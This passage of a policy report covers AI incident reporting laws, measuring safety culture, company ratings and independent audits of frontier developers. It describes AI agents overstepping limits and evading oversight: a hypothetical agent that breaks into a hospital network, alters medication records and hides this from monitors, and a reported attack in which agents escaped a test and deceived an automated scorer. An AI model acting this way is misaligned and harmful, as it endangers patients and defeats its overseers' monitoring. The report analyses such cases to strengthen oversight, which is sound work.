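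Article 73 will matter in practice from December 2027, when the delayed rules on high-risk systems start to apply. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than the article's deadlines. The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. California's November proposals would require faster reports than SB 53 does.

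### Noticed on Monday, understood on Thursday

Suppose a developer covered by the Californian, New York and EU rules is testing an agent internally.

- **Monday 1 February 2027, 9:00:** A monitor shows that the agent has connected to an outside network. The on-call engineer stops the test and copies the logs.
- **Tuesday 10:00:** The logs show that the network belongs to a hospital, and the company calls the hospital.
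- **Wednesday 12:00:** The hospital says someone has changed its medication records and that patients could receive the wrong dose.
- **Thursday 15:00:** Investigators confirm that the agent broke in, changed the records and hid its actions from the company's monitors.

The table compares the deadlines if each clock started at the first alert with those if it started at the confirmation.

| Report | Counted from Monday's alert | Counted from Thursday's confirmation |
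|---|---|---|
| New York, 72 hours | Thursday 4 February, 9:00 | Sunday 7 February, 15:00 |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | Saturday 6 February | Tuesday 9 February |
| California, 15 days | Tuesday 16 February | Friday 19 February |

The reporting period under the EU code probably starts on Tuesday, when the company has good reason to suspect that its model was involved in a breach, so the report would be due on Sunday 7 February. If the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption to the hospital's operations, the two-day deadline would apply instead.

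California's 24-hour deadline is the most urgent. The company learns of the danger to patients on Wednesday at noon, so it should report by noon on Thursday, three hours before it understands what happened. It could argue that it had not yet discovered a critical safety incident, but that argument would be hard to defend if patients received wrong doses while the company waited.

A company can file an early report before it knows the cause. On New York's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement and whether the event involved internal use of the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. By Tuesday the company could write that a model under internal test had connected to a hospital's network, that the company had stopped the test and told the hospital, and that it did not yet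 know whether the model had broken in. It should label any suspicions as such. SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report.

### What counts as discovery

SB 53 gives companies 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. An analysis from the California Legislature describes the period as 15 days from the incident itself, but the statute's wording is binding. The statute doesn't define discovery, which leaves open whether an engineer's suspicion is enough to start the 15 days.

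New York's reporting rule has changed more than once. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. When the governor signed the law in December, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) described the reporting period as starting once the company has determined that an incident occurred. The final version followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawyers should check its exact wording, and the response team should plan for the earlier starting point.

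If the reporting deadline runs from when a company confirms an incident, the company can gain time by investigating slowly. If it ran from the first alert, a company with 200 alerts a year and three real incidents would have to send regulators 197 false alarms. Reasonable suspicion is a sensible compromise, but the company then has to record when the suspicion arose and who had it. Regulators could argue that the company knew whatever its on-call engineer knew. If OpenAI's rules had treated the events of May and June as reportable, OpenAI could not safely have relied on its leaders' ignorance of them.

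### Are incidents during testing covered?

Both states' forms include questions about internal use, which shows that legislators expected some incidents to happen before release. The EU code also covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development.

The Hugging Face attack is still hard to classify under California law. It caused no known deaths or injuries and nothing close to $1 billion in damage, so the first three definitions probably don't fit. The fourth might, because the agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI could say that this happened in a test of hacking ability. A regulator could answer that OpenAI designed the test to measure how well models attack the software provided, and didn't intend the models to falsify records or attack another company. The regulator would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic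 risk.

Under the EU code, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI recognised its models' involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. The Next Web points out that the wiki posts fit neither that category nor the one for serious harm. A company should therefore have its own category for unauthorised behaviour that harms nobody, or its staff may conclude that they don't need to report an event unless the law sets a deadline.

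### Is early disclosure punished or rewarded?

OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack a day after finding the link. Within weeks, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it and 15 states had asked it to preserve evidence. California sued it in November. A manager at another company could conclude that being open about an incident leads to legal action.

But OpenAI had little chance of keeping this incident quiet. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told the police. Hugging Face also found OpenAI's address in its own investigation. The states were responding to the attack as well, so their actions don't show that OpenAI would have fared better by waiting. Openness also had some benefits. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.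 By contrast, OpenAI's silence about the wiki caused a second controversy over an event that might otherwise have attracted little attention.

METR's staff wrote that they were conscious that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI's terms and proposed compulsory investigations above a set level of severity. Investigators would then not depend on being invited back. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and accepts that a full investigation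 could take months.

California makes it less risky for companies to report incidents candidly by exempting the reports from public records requests. The reports can go to legislators and the governor, sometimes with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). Other developers, however, cannot see the reports or learn from them. The state's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, and its usefulness will depend on whether it describes causes in enough detail for other companies to check their own systems. Regulators could also follow aviation's example by lowering the penalty for companies that report promptly and raising it for those that conceal incidents.

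## Measuring whether a safety culture is real

Boards, regulators and customers want to know, before anything goes wrong, whether a company's staff notice danger and act on it. Developers that sign the EU code of practice also have a compliance reason to measure this, because the AI Office can ask them for evidence of a healthy risk culture.

### What Measure 8.3 expects

Measure 8.3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture and making sure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. The measure lists seven example indicators, and the table adds evidence that a company might offer for each.

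| Indicator in the code | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | An email from the chief executive | Staff can name the test result that would stop their next launch |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | A policy that invites challenge | Dated objections, with the replies and outcomes |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | A statement that safety staff are independent | Pay and promotion records of people who delayed a launch |
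| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | One company-wide average | Results by role and team, with response rates |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | The number of reports | A random sample of reports, followed from receipt to repair |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | A record that the email went out | A spot check of whether staff can find the policy |
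| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose systemic risks on reasonable grounds | No lawsuits | Reviews, pay and departures of people who reported, compared with their colleagues' |

These are examples joined by "and/or", so a signatory does not have to show all seven. The code also sets no minimum standard. A company could point to an email from its chief executive and an annual reminder about whistleblowing, which take almost no effort, and claim that it had promoted a healthy culture. But its duties under the EU Whistleblower Directive would still apply.

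Under Measure 10.1, signatories may keep their records in different places and compile them when the AI Office asks, but a company that has never recorded objections or exceptions will have little to compile.

The public will see even less, because signatories to the code need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only under limited conditions. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised the code for this. Outsiders who want to judge a company's culture therefore depend heavily on what the company chooses to disclose.

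### Surveys, and what an average hides

Surveys measure safety climate, which is narrower than safety culture. One definition of safety climate, quoted in *A Safety Climate Framework for Improving Health and Safety*, is employees' shared perceptions of how safety management works in practice "at a particular moment in time". Britain's Health and Safety Executive divides safety culture into psychological, behavioural and corporate dimensions, and these perceptions belong to the first. A survey can show that staff trust a safeguard, but not whether it works.

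Suppose a developer asks 200 employees whether they could stop a launch if they saw a serious danger. Of the 40 managers, 36 (90%) say yes, but only 88 of the 160 engineers (55%) do. The company average is 62%, and a board that saw only that figure would not know that 72 engineers think they couldn't stop a launch. Engineers will often be the first to see a fault, so the gap between them and their managers matters more than the average.

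The average can also rise without any engineer feeling safer. If the company had 140 managers who answered in the same proportions, the average would be 71%. That would pass the 70% mark the Future of Life Institute suggests for a similar question, even though 45% of the engineers said no.

Breaking the results down further helps. Suppose 40 of the engineers test models for dangerous behaviour, and only 10 of them (25%) say they could stop a launch, compared with 78 of the other 120 engineers (65%). The testers' answer is the most worrying result in the survey, and the board would miss it even if it saw the engineers' average.

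Smaller groups make it easier to guess who said what. A company can ask an outside firm to hold the raw answers, give managers no figures for teams of fewer than ten, and report serious problems in small teams directly to the board.

Managers can also influence the result by running the survey just after paying bonuses, hinting that a bad score will hurt the team, or asking whether "safety matters here", which almost everyone will say yes to. A low response rate also makes the result less certain. If only 100 of the 160 engineers answered and 55 said yes, the share of all engineers who would say yes could be anywhere from 34% to 72%.

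Questions about events are harder to answer with a slogan. The company could ask employees whether they saw a safety problem in the past year and did not report it. It could also ask them which result would stop the next launch and whom they would tell, then check their answers against the framework.

### Interviews and observation

Interviews can explain why 72 engineers said no. Some may not know the procedure, and training would help them. Training wouldn't help others, who may know the procedure but have watched a colleague's career suffer after using it. The panel that reviewed Boeing used surveys and interviews, and could compare what employees told it with the company's documents.

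A company can spoil interviews by choosing the participants, coaching them or sending a manager to sit in. The interviewer should pick names at random from the full staff list and include contractors and people who recently left. The company should let outside auditors choose participants the same way.

An observer can sit in on a launch review and note who speaks, who has to prove their case, and whether the minutes record objections accurately. People may behave better while someone is watching, so the observer should attend several meetings and compare them with the minutes of earlier ones. The observer can also time unannounced drills, for example by measuring how long a team takes to stop a test after an alert. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA credit for committing in its framework to regular safety drills.

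### Records of what the company did

Records are harder to fake than opinions, but a company can game them too.

| Record | What it can show | How a company could game it | A useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launches delayed on safety grounds | Whether concerns change decisions | Relabel ordinary engineering delays | Look for a written objection that predates the delay |
| Time to close findings | Whether the company fixes known faults | Close easy findings first | Report the oldest serious finding still open |
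| Near-miss reports | Whether staff report small failures | Set a quota and count trivial events | Compare reports with automatic logs |
| Exceptions granted | How often the company departs from its rules | Loosen the rule so that nobody needs an exception | List rule changes next to exceptions |
| Turnover of safety staff | Whether people who challenge decisions stay | Move people to other teams before they leave | Have an outsider conduct exit interviews |

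Suppose a safety team has 50 findings. The company closes 45 minor ones in five days each and leaves five serious ones open for 200 days. It can truthfully report an average closing time of five days, because that average covers only closed findings. Including the open findings at their current age raises the average to 24.5 days. The age of the oldest open finding is the clearest warning sign.

A rise in near-miss reports can be good news, because staff may be reporting more of what happens. If automatic logs show 100 attempted escapes by AI agents in each of two years, and staff reports of them rise from 20 to 60, the rise comes from better reporting, not more dangerous agents. Without the logs, the same rise could mean either better reporting or worse behaviour.

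A low number of exceptions can also be misleading. A developer that raises its acceptable failure rate to fit a test result lowers its safety standard without having to grant an exception.

Turnover figures are weak evidence in small teams. Suppose 15% of a company's staff leave each year, and it loses three of its 12 safety researchers (25%) in one year. Even if safety researchers were no more likely to leave than other staff, the company would have about a one in four chance of losing at least three. The reasons departing researchers give will be more useful than the turnover rate.

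Kroll and colleagues warn that people can start to do risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. Paying a bonus for any of these numbers would encourage that. A board will learn more by comparing several measures and asking about conflicts between them, such as a high survey score in a team that hasn't reported a near miss for a year.

### Does a better climate mean fewer accidents?

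Researchers in other industries have compared safety climate with workplace accidents and injuries for decades. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, generally find that workplaces with a better climate have fewer accidents. The correlations are modest, often around −0.2 to −0.3. At −0.25, differences in climate account for about 6% of the variation in accidents.

The order of measurement affects how much a study can prove. If researchers ask about safety climate after an accident, staff may rate their company badly because of the accident.

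- **Climate measured first:** In a 2006 meta-analysis, the psychologist Sharon Clarke found that the relationship held across different settings only in studies that counted accidents after measuring climate. This is the better evidence that climate can serve as a warning.
- **Accidents counted first:** Jeremy Beus and colleagues found in a 2010 meta-analysis that past injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Studies that mix the two designs can therefore make climate look more useful as a forecast than it is.

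Beus and colleagues also found that safety climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, so an old survey is a poor guide to current conditions. Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of climate.

Poor reporting complicates all these results. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* cites research linking a poor safety climate to under-reporting of accidents, which would make bad workplaces look safer than they are. In the paper's own data, safety climate was related to accident risk only through job stress.

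Even if safety climate scores reliably predicted accidents, that would not prove that improving the climate prevents them. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* included no studies that tried to reduce accidents by changing safety culture. It did include 11 studies of changing safety climate or norms, but only two were randomised trials, and seven relied on setting goals and giving feedback. This is weak evidence for buying a culture programme.

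### Why this evidence does not cover catastrophes

Most of these studies count common injuries, such as falls and cuts, and a company can prevent those while neglecting a much larger hazard. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by the former US Secretary of State James Baker later found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was properly managing the risk of explosions and toxic releases. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating fewer offensive chatbot answers as a sign that it had controlled its agents.

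Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether a survey measures safety culture accurately. Suppose a good culture halves a developer's annual chance of causing a catastrophe, from 2% to 1%. The chance that 12 developers cause none over five years is then 30% if their cultures are poor and 55% if they are good. Five years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of culture they had.

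The people at risk are also different. A construction worker who ignores a missing guardrail may fall, so he has a personal reason to care about the safety climate on his site. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network, the harm falls on patients and probably not on the engineer who let the test continue. Job stress might still lead that engineer to miss an alert, but nobody has shown that the correlations from construction sites apply to AI engineers.

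AI companies can instead study smaller, more frequent events, such as agents leaving their test environments. If teams with a worse safety climate report these events late or stop tests slowly, the company has a reason to intervene. It would still have to assume that the same habits matter in a catastrophe.

### How outsiders rate AI companies

Two nonprofit organisations publish detailed ratings that touch on safety culture. One is SaferAI, which specialises in AI risk management. In a study first published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, and two other researchers reviewed all the scores. Overall results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%.

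Three of the criteria concern culture:

| Criterion | Selected scores |
|---|---|
| Tone from the top | Anthropic, G42, xAI and Amazon 50%; Google DeepMind and Meta 10% |
| Risk awareness in daily work | NVIDIA 75%; Anthropic and xAI 50%; eight of the 12 companies 10% or less |
| Speaking up | Anthropic and G42 90%; Microsoft and xAI 75%; OpenAI 25% |

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers more than frameworks. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, including company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Outside experts graded the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades for governance and accountability, the area closest to culture.

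| Company | Overall score | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Neither organisation is disinterested. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company it ranked third, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and most of its money came from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. One of the institute's indicators records whether a company answered its questionnaire, and another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence that the institute organised.

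The ratings are not fully independent of each other. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, although its own experts gave the grades. If a company scores well on safety frameworks in both ratings, the two scores may be based on the same documents.

### Words and conduct

xAI shows how much the result depends on what raters read. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for tone partly because its framework states that the company "seriously considers safety and security". They gave it 75% for speaking up because it promises whistleblower protections. The institute's experts, with a wider range of evidence, gave xAI an F for governance and accountability. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results.

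Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for tone after assessing the May 2025 version of its policy. The score rested partly on the pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. It may still describe the leaders' attitude, but there is now less evidence for it.

Scores based on documents can also be too low. Stelling and colleagues accept that they may underrate a company that has good habits but publishes little because its lawyers are cautious, and overrate one that publishes a great deal because it has a talented policy writer. They also accept that outsiders can't tell the two apart without independent audits. They respond that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly. A detailed promise may expose a company to legal claims, but they regard that exposure as part of the accountability a framework should provide.

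This is a good answer for thresholds and audit commitments, which outsiders can use to hold a company to its word. It is less convincing for tone, because saying that it takes safety seriously doesn't commit a company to anything that anyone could check.

The institute also considers how companies behave. Its experts thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for its treatment of Sarah Wynn-Williams and other critics. But this approach depends on conflicts becoming public. The experts disagreed about companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported. The institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

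Companies could give raters better evidence by publishing how many launches they put on hold, the age of their oldest serious finding and their survey results by role. The institute notes that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the nine AI companies earned any points for measuring whether its own reporting system works.

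## Arranging independent audits

Outside raters mostly have to judge an AI company by what it publishes. An independent auditor can read the test logs and interview the engineers, but its conclusions are useful only if readers can trust that the company did not shape them.

### Four kinds of check

Companies sometimes call any outside check an audit, although the checks answer different questions.

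| Check | What it examines | Who does it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | What a model can do and how it behaves | The company or outside testers | Whether the company acts on the results |
| Certification | Whether a management system meets a published standard | A certification body | Whether a particular model is safe |
| Internal audit | Whether the company's processes work | Employees who report to the board | Problems that employees are reluctant to report |
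| Independent audit | Whether the company's safety claims are true and its practices meet stated criteria | A body outside the company's control | Whatever the company hides or the auditor does not sample |

Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI had outside groups run model evaluations for deception and hacking ability. An auditor would also have asked whether the people who approved the release had seen the results, and whether anyone had cut the tests short.

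METR came closer to an audit when it reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees.

### From scope to follow-up

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any AI agent that fails more than 1% of its safety tests, and an auditor checks whether it kept that promise over the past year.

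1. Agree the scope. The contract names the risks, systems and period that the audit covers, and the report later explains anything it left out.
2. Fix the criteria. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what counts as a failed test and what counts as a release, including release to the company's own staff.
3. Get access. The company provides the models, test logs, decision records and staff that the auditor asks for. If it refuses without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what is missing.
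4. Gather evidence. The auditor reruns some of the tests, compares the results with the records, and asks staff how they made the decisions.
5. Write the findings. The company can correct factual errors in the draft and reply to the conclusions, but the auditor decides what the report concludes.
6. Publish. The board gets the full report. The public gets a version without legitimate secrets, which still gives the scope, the conclusions, the reasons and the auditor's reservations.
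7. Follow up. The company gives each fault an owner and a deadline, and the auditor tests the repair. The conclusions lapse if the company changes the system enough to undermine them.

The auditor has to choose the sample and make it large enough. If the developer made 40 releases and broke its promise in four, an auditor who examined ten at random would have a 30% chance of missing all four. With a sample of 20, the chance would fall to about 5%.

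An adverse finding stops a release only if the company's own rules or the law require it. A company should therefore decide in advance which findings will put a launch on hold. If the auditor finds that a large developer broke its published framework, California's Attorney General could also use that finding to seek a penalty under SB 53.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the market they recommend.

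| Level | Length and access | What it could detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, some internal documents and a few interviews | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps between policy and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, decision records and interviews across teams | Negligence, selective reporting of tests, and rules that staff ignore | $1 million or more |
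| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even by a company with great resources | Several million dollars a year |

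Brundage and colleagues describe these cost estimates as very uncertain. They think every frontier developer should have at least a level 1 audit, and that the most advanced developers should soon aim for level 2. As of January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

An auditor at level 1 takes most of what the company says on trust. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. If a developer announces a successful audit without giving the level, customers cannot tell which kind of audit it was.

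### Why auditors should examine culture

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the whole company because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. A developer may put strong safeguards on its public chatbot but let its staff use a much less restricted version. Or it may protect the chatbot well but store the model's weights insecurely, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

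In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke out of an internal test, so an auditor who examined only the version of ChatGPT on sale would have missed the danger.

Culture also affects how much an auditor can trust a company's documents. A safety report needs more checking if its writer's bonus depended on the launch. If several engineers say in interviews that their team routinely skips a step, the auditor knows which logs to read. Interviews can also reveal warnings that nobody wrote down.

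Auditors still have no accepted, detailed criteria for a good safety culture. They can report, for example, that staff bypassed a rule in six of 20 cases, but they have to judge for themselves whether this amounts to a poor culture. Companies and auditors should keep findings and judgements separate in the report.

### What the law requires

The clearest duty is in Illinois, where SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. They should start keeping the evidence well before then. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. An auditor in 2028 will learn little about a release decision if staff reconstruct the reasons months afterwards.

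California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess the safety of AI models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to Random Lengths News. These laws mainly create a supply of qualified auditors. The state's November recommendations would require developers to use them.

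The EU code requires outside model evaluations, which are narrower than an audit of the company. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed or they cannot find suitable evaluators after an early search. If they cannot find evaluators, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. They must include any external evaluators' reports in the Model Report they send to the AI Office.

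The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework, if followed, keeps catastrophic risk acceptably low. This second requirement would close a gap in California's SB 53, which lets a developer comply by following a weak framework.

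According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the opinion newsletter amuse on X, the very large category covers companies with revenue above $5 billion that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The Department of Commerce would license their assessors. Representative Josh Gottheimer says outside audits alone are not enough and prefers mandatory government review of the most advanced models. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

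### Who may audit

No single profession has all the skills these audits require. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists from security firms, accounting firms and AI testing organisations, and take responsibility for the combined result. The lead auditor should not directly own shares in the company it audits, and its pay should not depend on its findings. It should also keep audits separate from any consulting work and disclose its other ties to the company.

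Former employees of AI companies are a harder case, because they often know the most but still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would let them do narrow technical work on an audit if they disclose those shares, but would not let them lead it.

### The pressure to stay on good terms

Auditors face pressure even if nobody offers them money for a favorable result. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. After the Hugging Face attack, METR's investigators had described a similar worry about future invitations.

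Donations do not remove this pressure. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could survive without any one company's fees. But it cannot study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

The case of Enron, an American energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, shows how strong such pressure can be. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other work for Enron. In February 2001 Andersen's partners discussed whether to drop the client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

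Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a cap on the share of revenue an auditor may earn from one client, often 10% or 15%, would not have caught the problem. Having a public body assign the auditor would have addressed it more directly. Enron could still have complained about Bass, but it could not have threatened to take its business elsewhere.

| Remedy | How it helps | What it leaves unsolved |
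|---|---|---|
| Rotation | The auditor knows it will lose the client anyway | Each new auditor has to learn the systems, and few are available |
| State licensing | The state can remove an auditor that is incompetent or too close to its clients | The company still chooses among licensed auditors |
| Assignment by the state | The company cannot reward or punish an auditor by choosing who gets the work | Officials need enough expertise to match auditors to companies |
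| Pooled funding | The auditor's income does not come directly from the company it examines | The company may still control access |
| Embedded evaluators | The auditor sees daily work and can notice what a document omits | Evaluators may grow close to colleagues, and the company can end the arrangement |

The best evidence for assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a pooled fund comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, and some of their readings were rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

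The experiment tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about a company's culture. Even so, the results support assigning auditors to companies and paying them from a pooled fund. For AI companies, the law would also have to guarantee auditors access. California's November recommendations include licensing auditors and having the state consider assigning them.

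### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

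Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, evaluators at the middle level can publish without the company's approval, but those at the lowest, such as SecureBio, need it. Readers should therefore check the evaluator's access level when Anthropic cites an outside evaluation.

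OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research is examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. METR is looking for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and Goodfire is studying the internal workings of models during training. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's safety tests and plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results in release decisions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That study would come closest to an audit of the company's practices.

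The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's report. METR's terms come from reports by UA.News and CNA (*Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
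| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publication | No prior approval; Anthropic can remove only narrow kinds of information | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Openness about limits | METR can describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees | Apollo Research can explain its working conditions and their limits |

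OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that they do not have employee-level access.

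The terms of Anthropic's programme come much closer than those of OpenAI's to what the two companies promised. Both programmes were less than two months old in early December, so their terms are better evidence than any results. The programmes will face a harder test when an evaluator wants to publish something that could delay a release.

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak valuable or dangerous information. METR, for example, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on company premises and company computers. They can also separate the people who see a client's secrets from those who work with its rivals. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero,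 2026) reports that METR has done this for its team at Anthropic.

Redactions can also make a published audit hard to check. On 5 November, in a project separate from the embedded team's work, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but said the details could help others speed up too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A company with this concern could let a regulator or a second auditor read the full version and say publicly whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion.

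The largest developers can afford the audit fee. At $1 million, a level 2 audit would cost as much as SB 53's maximum fine and less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Staff time may be the greater burden, because the engineers who can answer an auditor's questions are often preparing the next release. Companies can reduce the time needed by keeping decision records in order and reusing the same evidence for different regulators.

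The shortage of auditors is the strongest objection. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team that size to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The shortage also makes it hard to rotate auditors, as METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

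If the law required audits before there were enough auditors, companies might wait months for one or accept a superficial check. One concern, raised in the newsletter amuse on X, is that such delays would hurt new developers most, though the FRONTIER Act would require the government to review each year whether the market has enough assessors. Legislators could start by requiring narrower audits of the largest companies, then cover more companies and broaden the audits as more auditors are trained. In the meantime, an auditor with a staff of six should examine a few important claims thoroughly and list what it did not examine.

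## Preparing for liability under consumer, tort and company law

An auditor's finding, a test log or an engineer's email can become evidence in a lawsuit even if the company has broken no AI statute. The plaintiff may sue under consumer protection law, company law or tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reminded companies in January 2025 that existing state laws covered developing and using AI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Legal Advisories*, and he sued OpenAI less than two years later.

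### California's case against OpenAI

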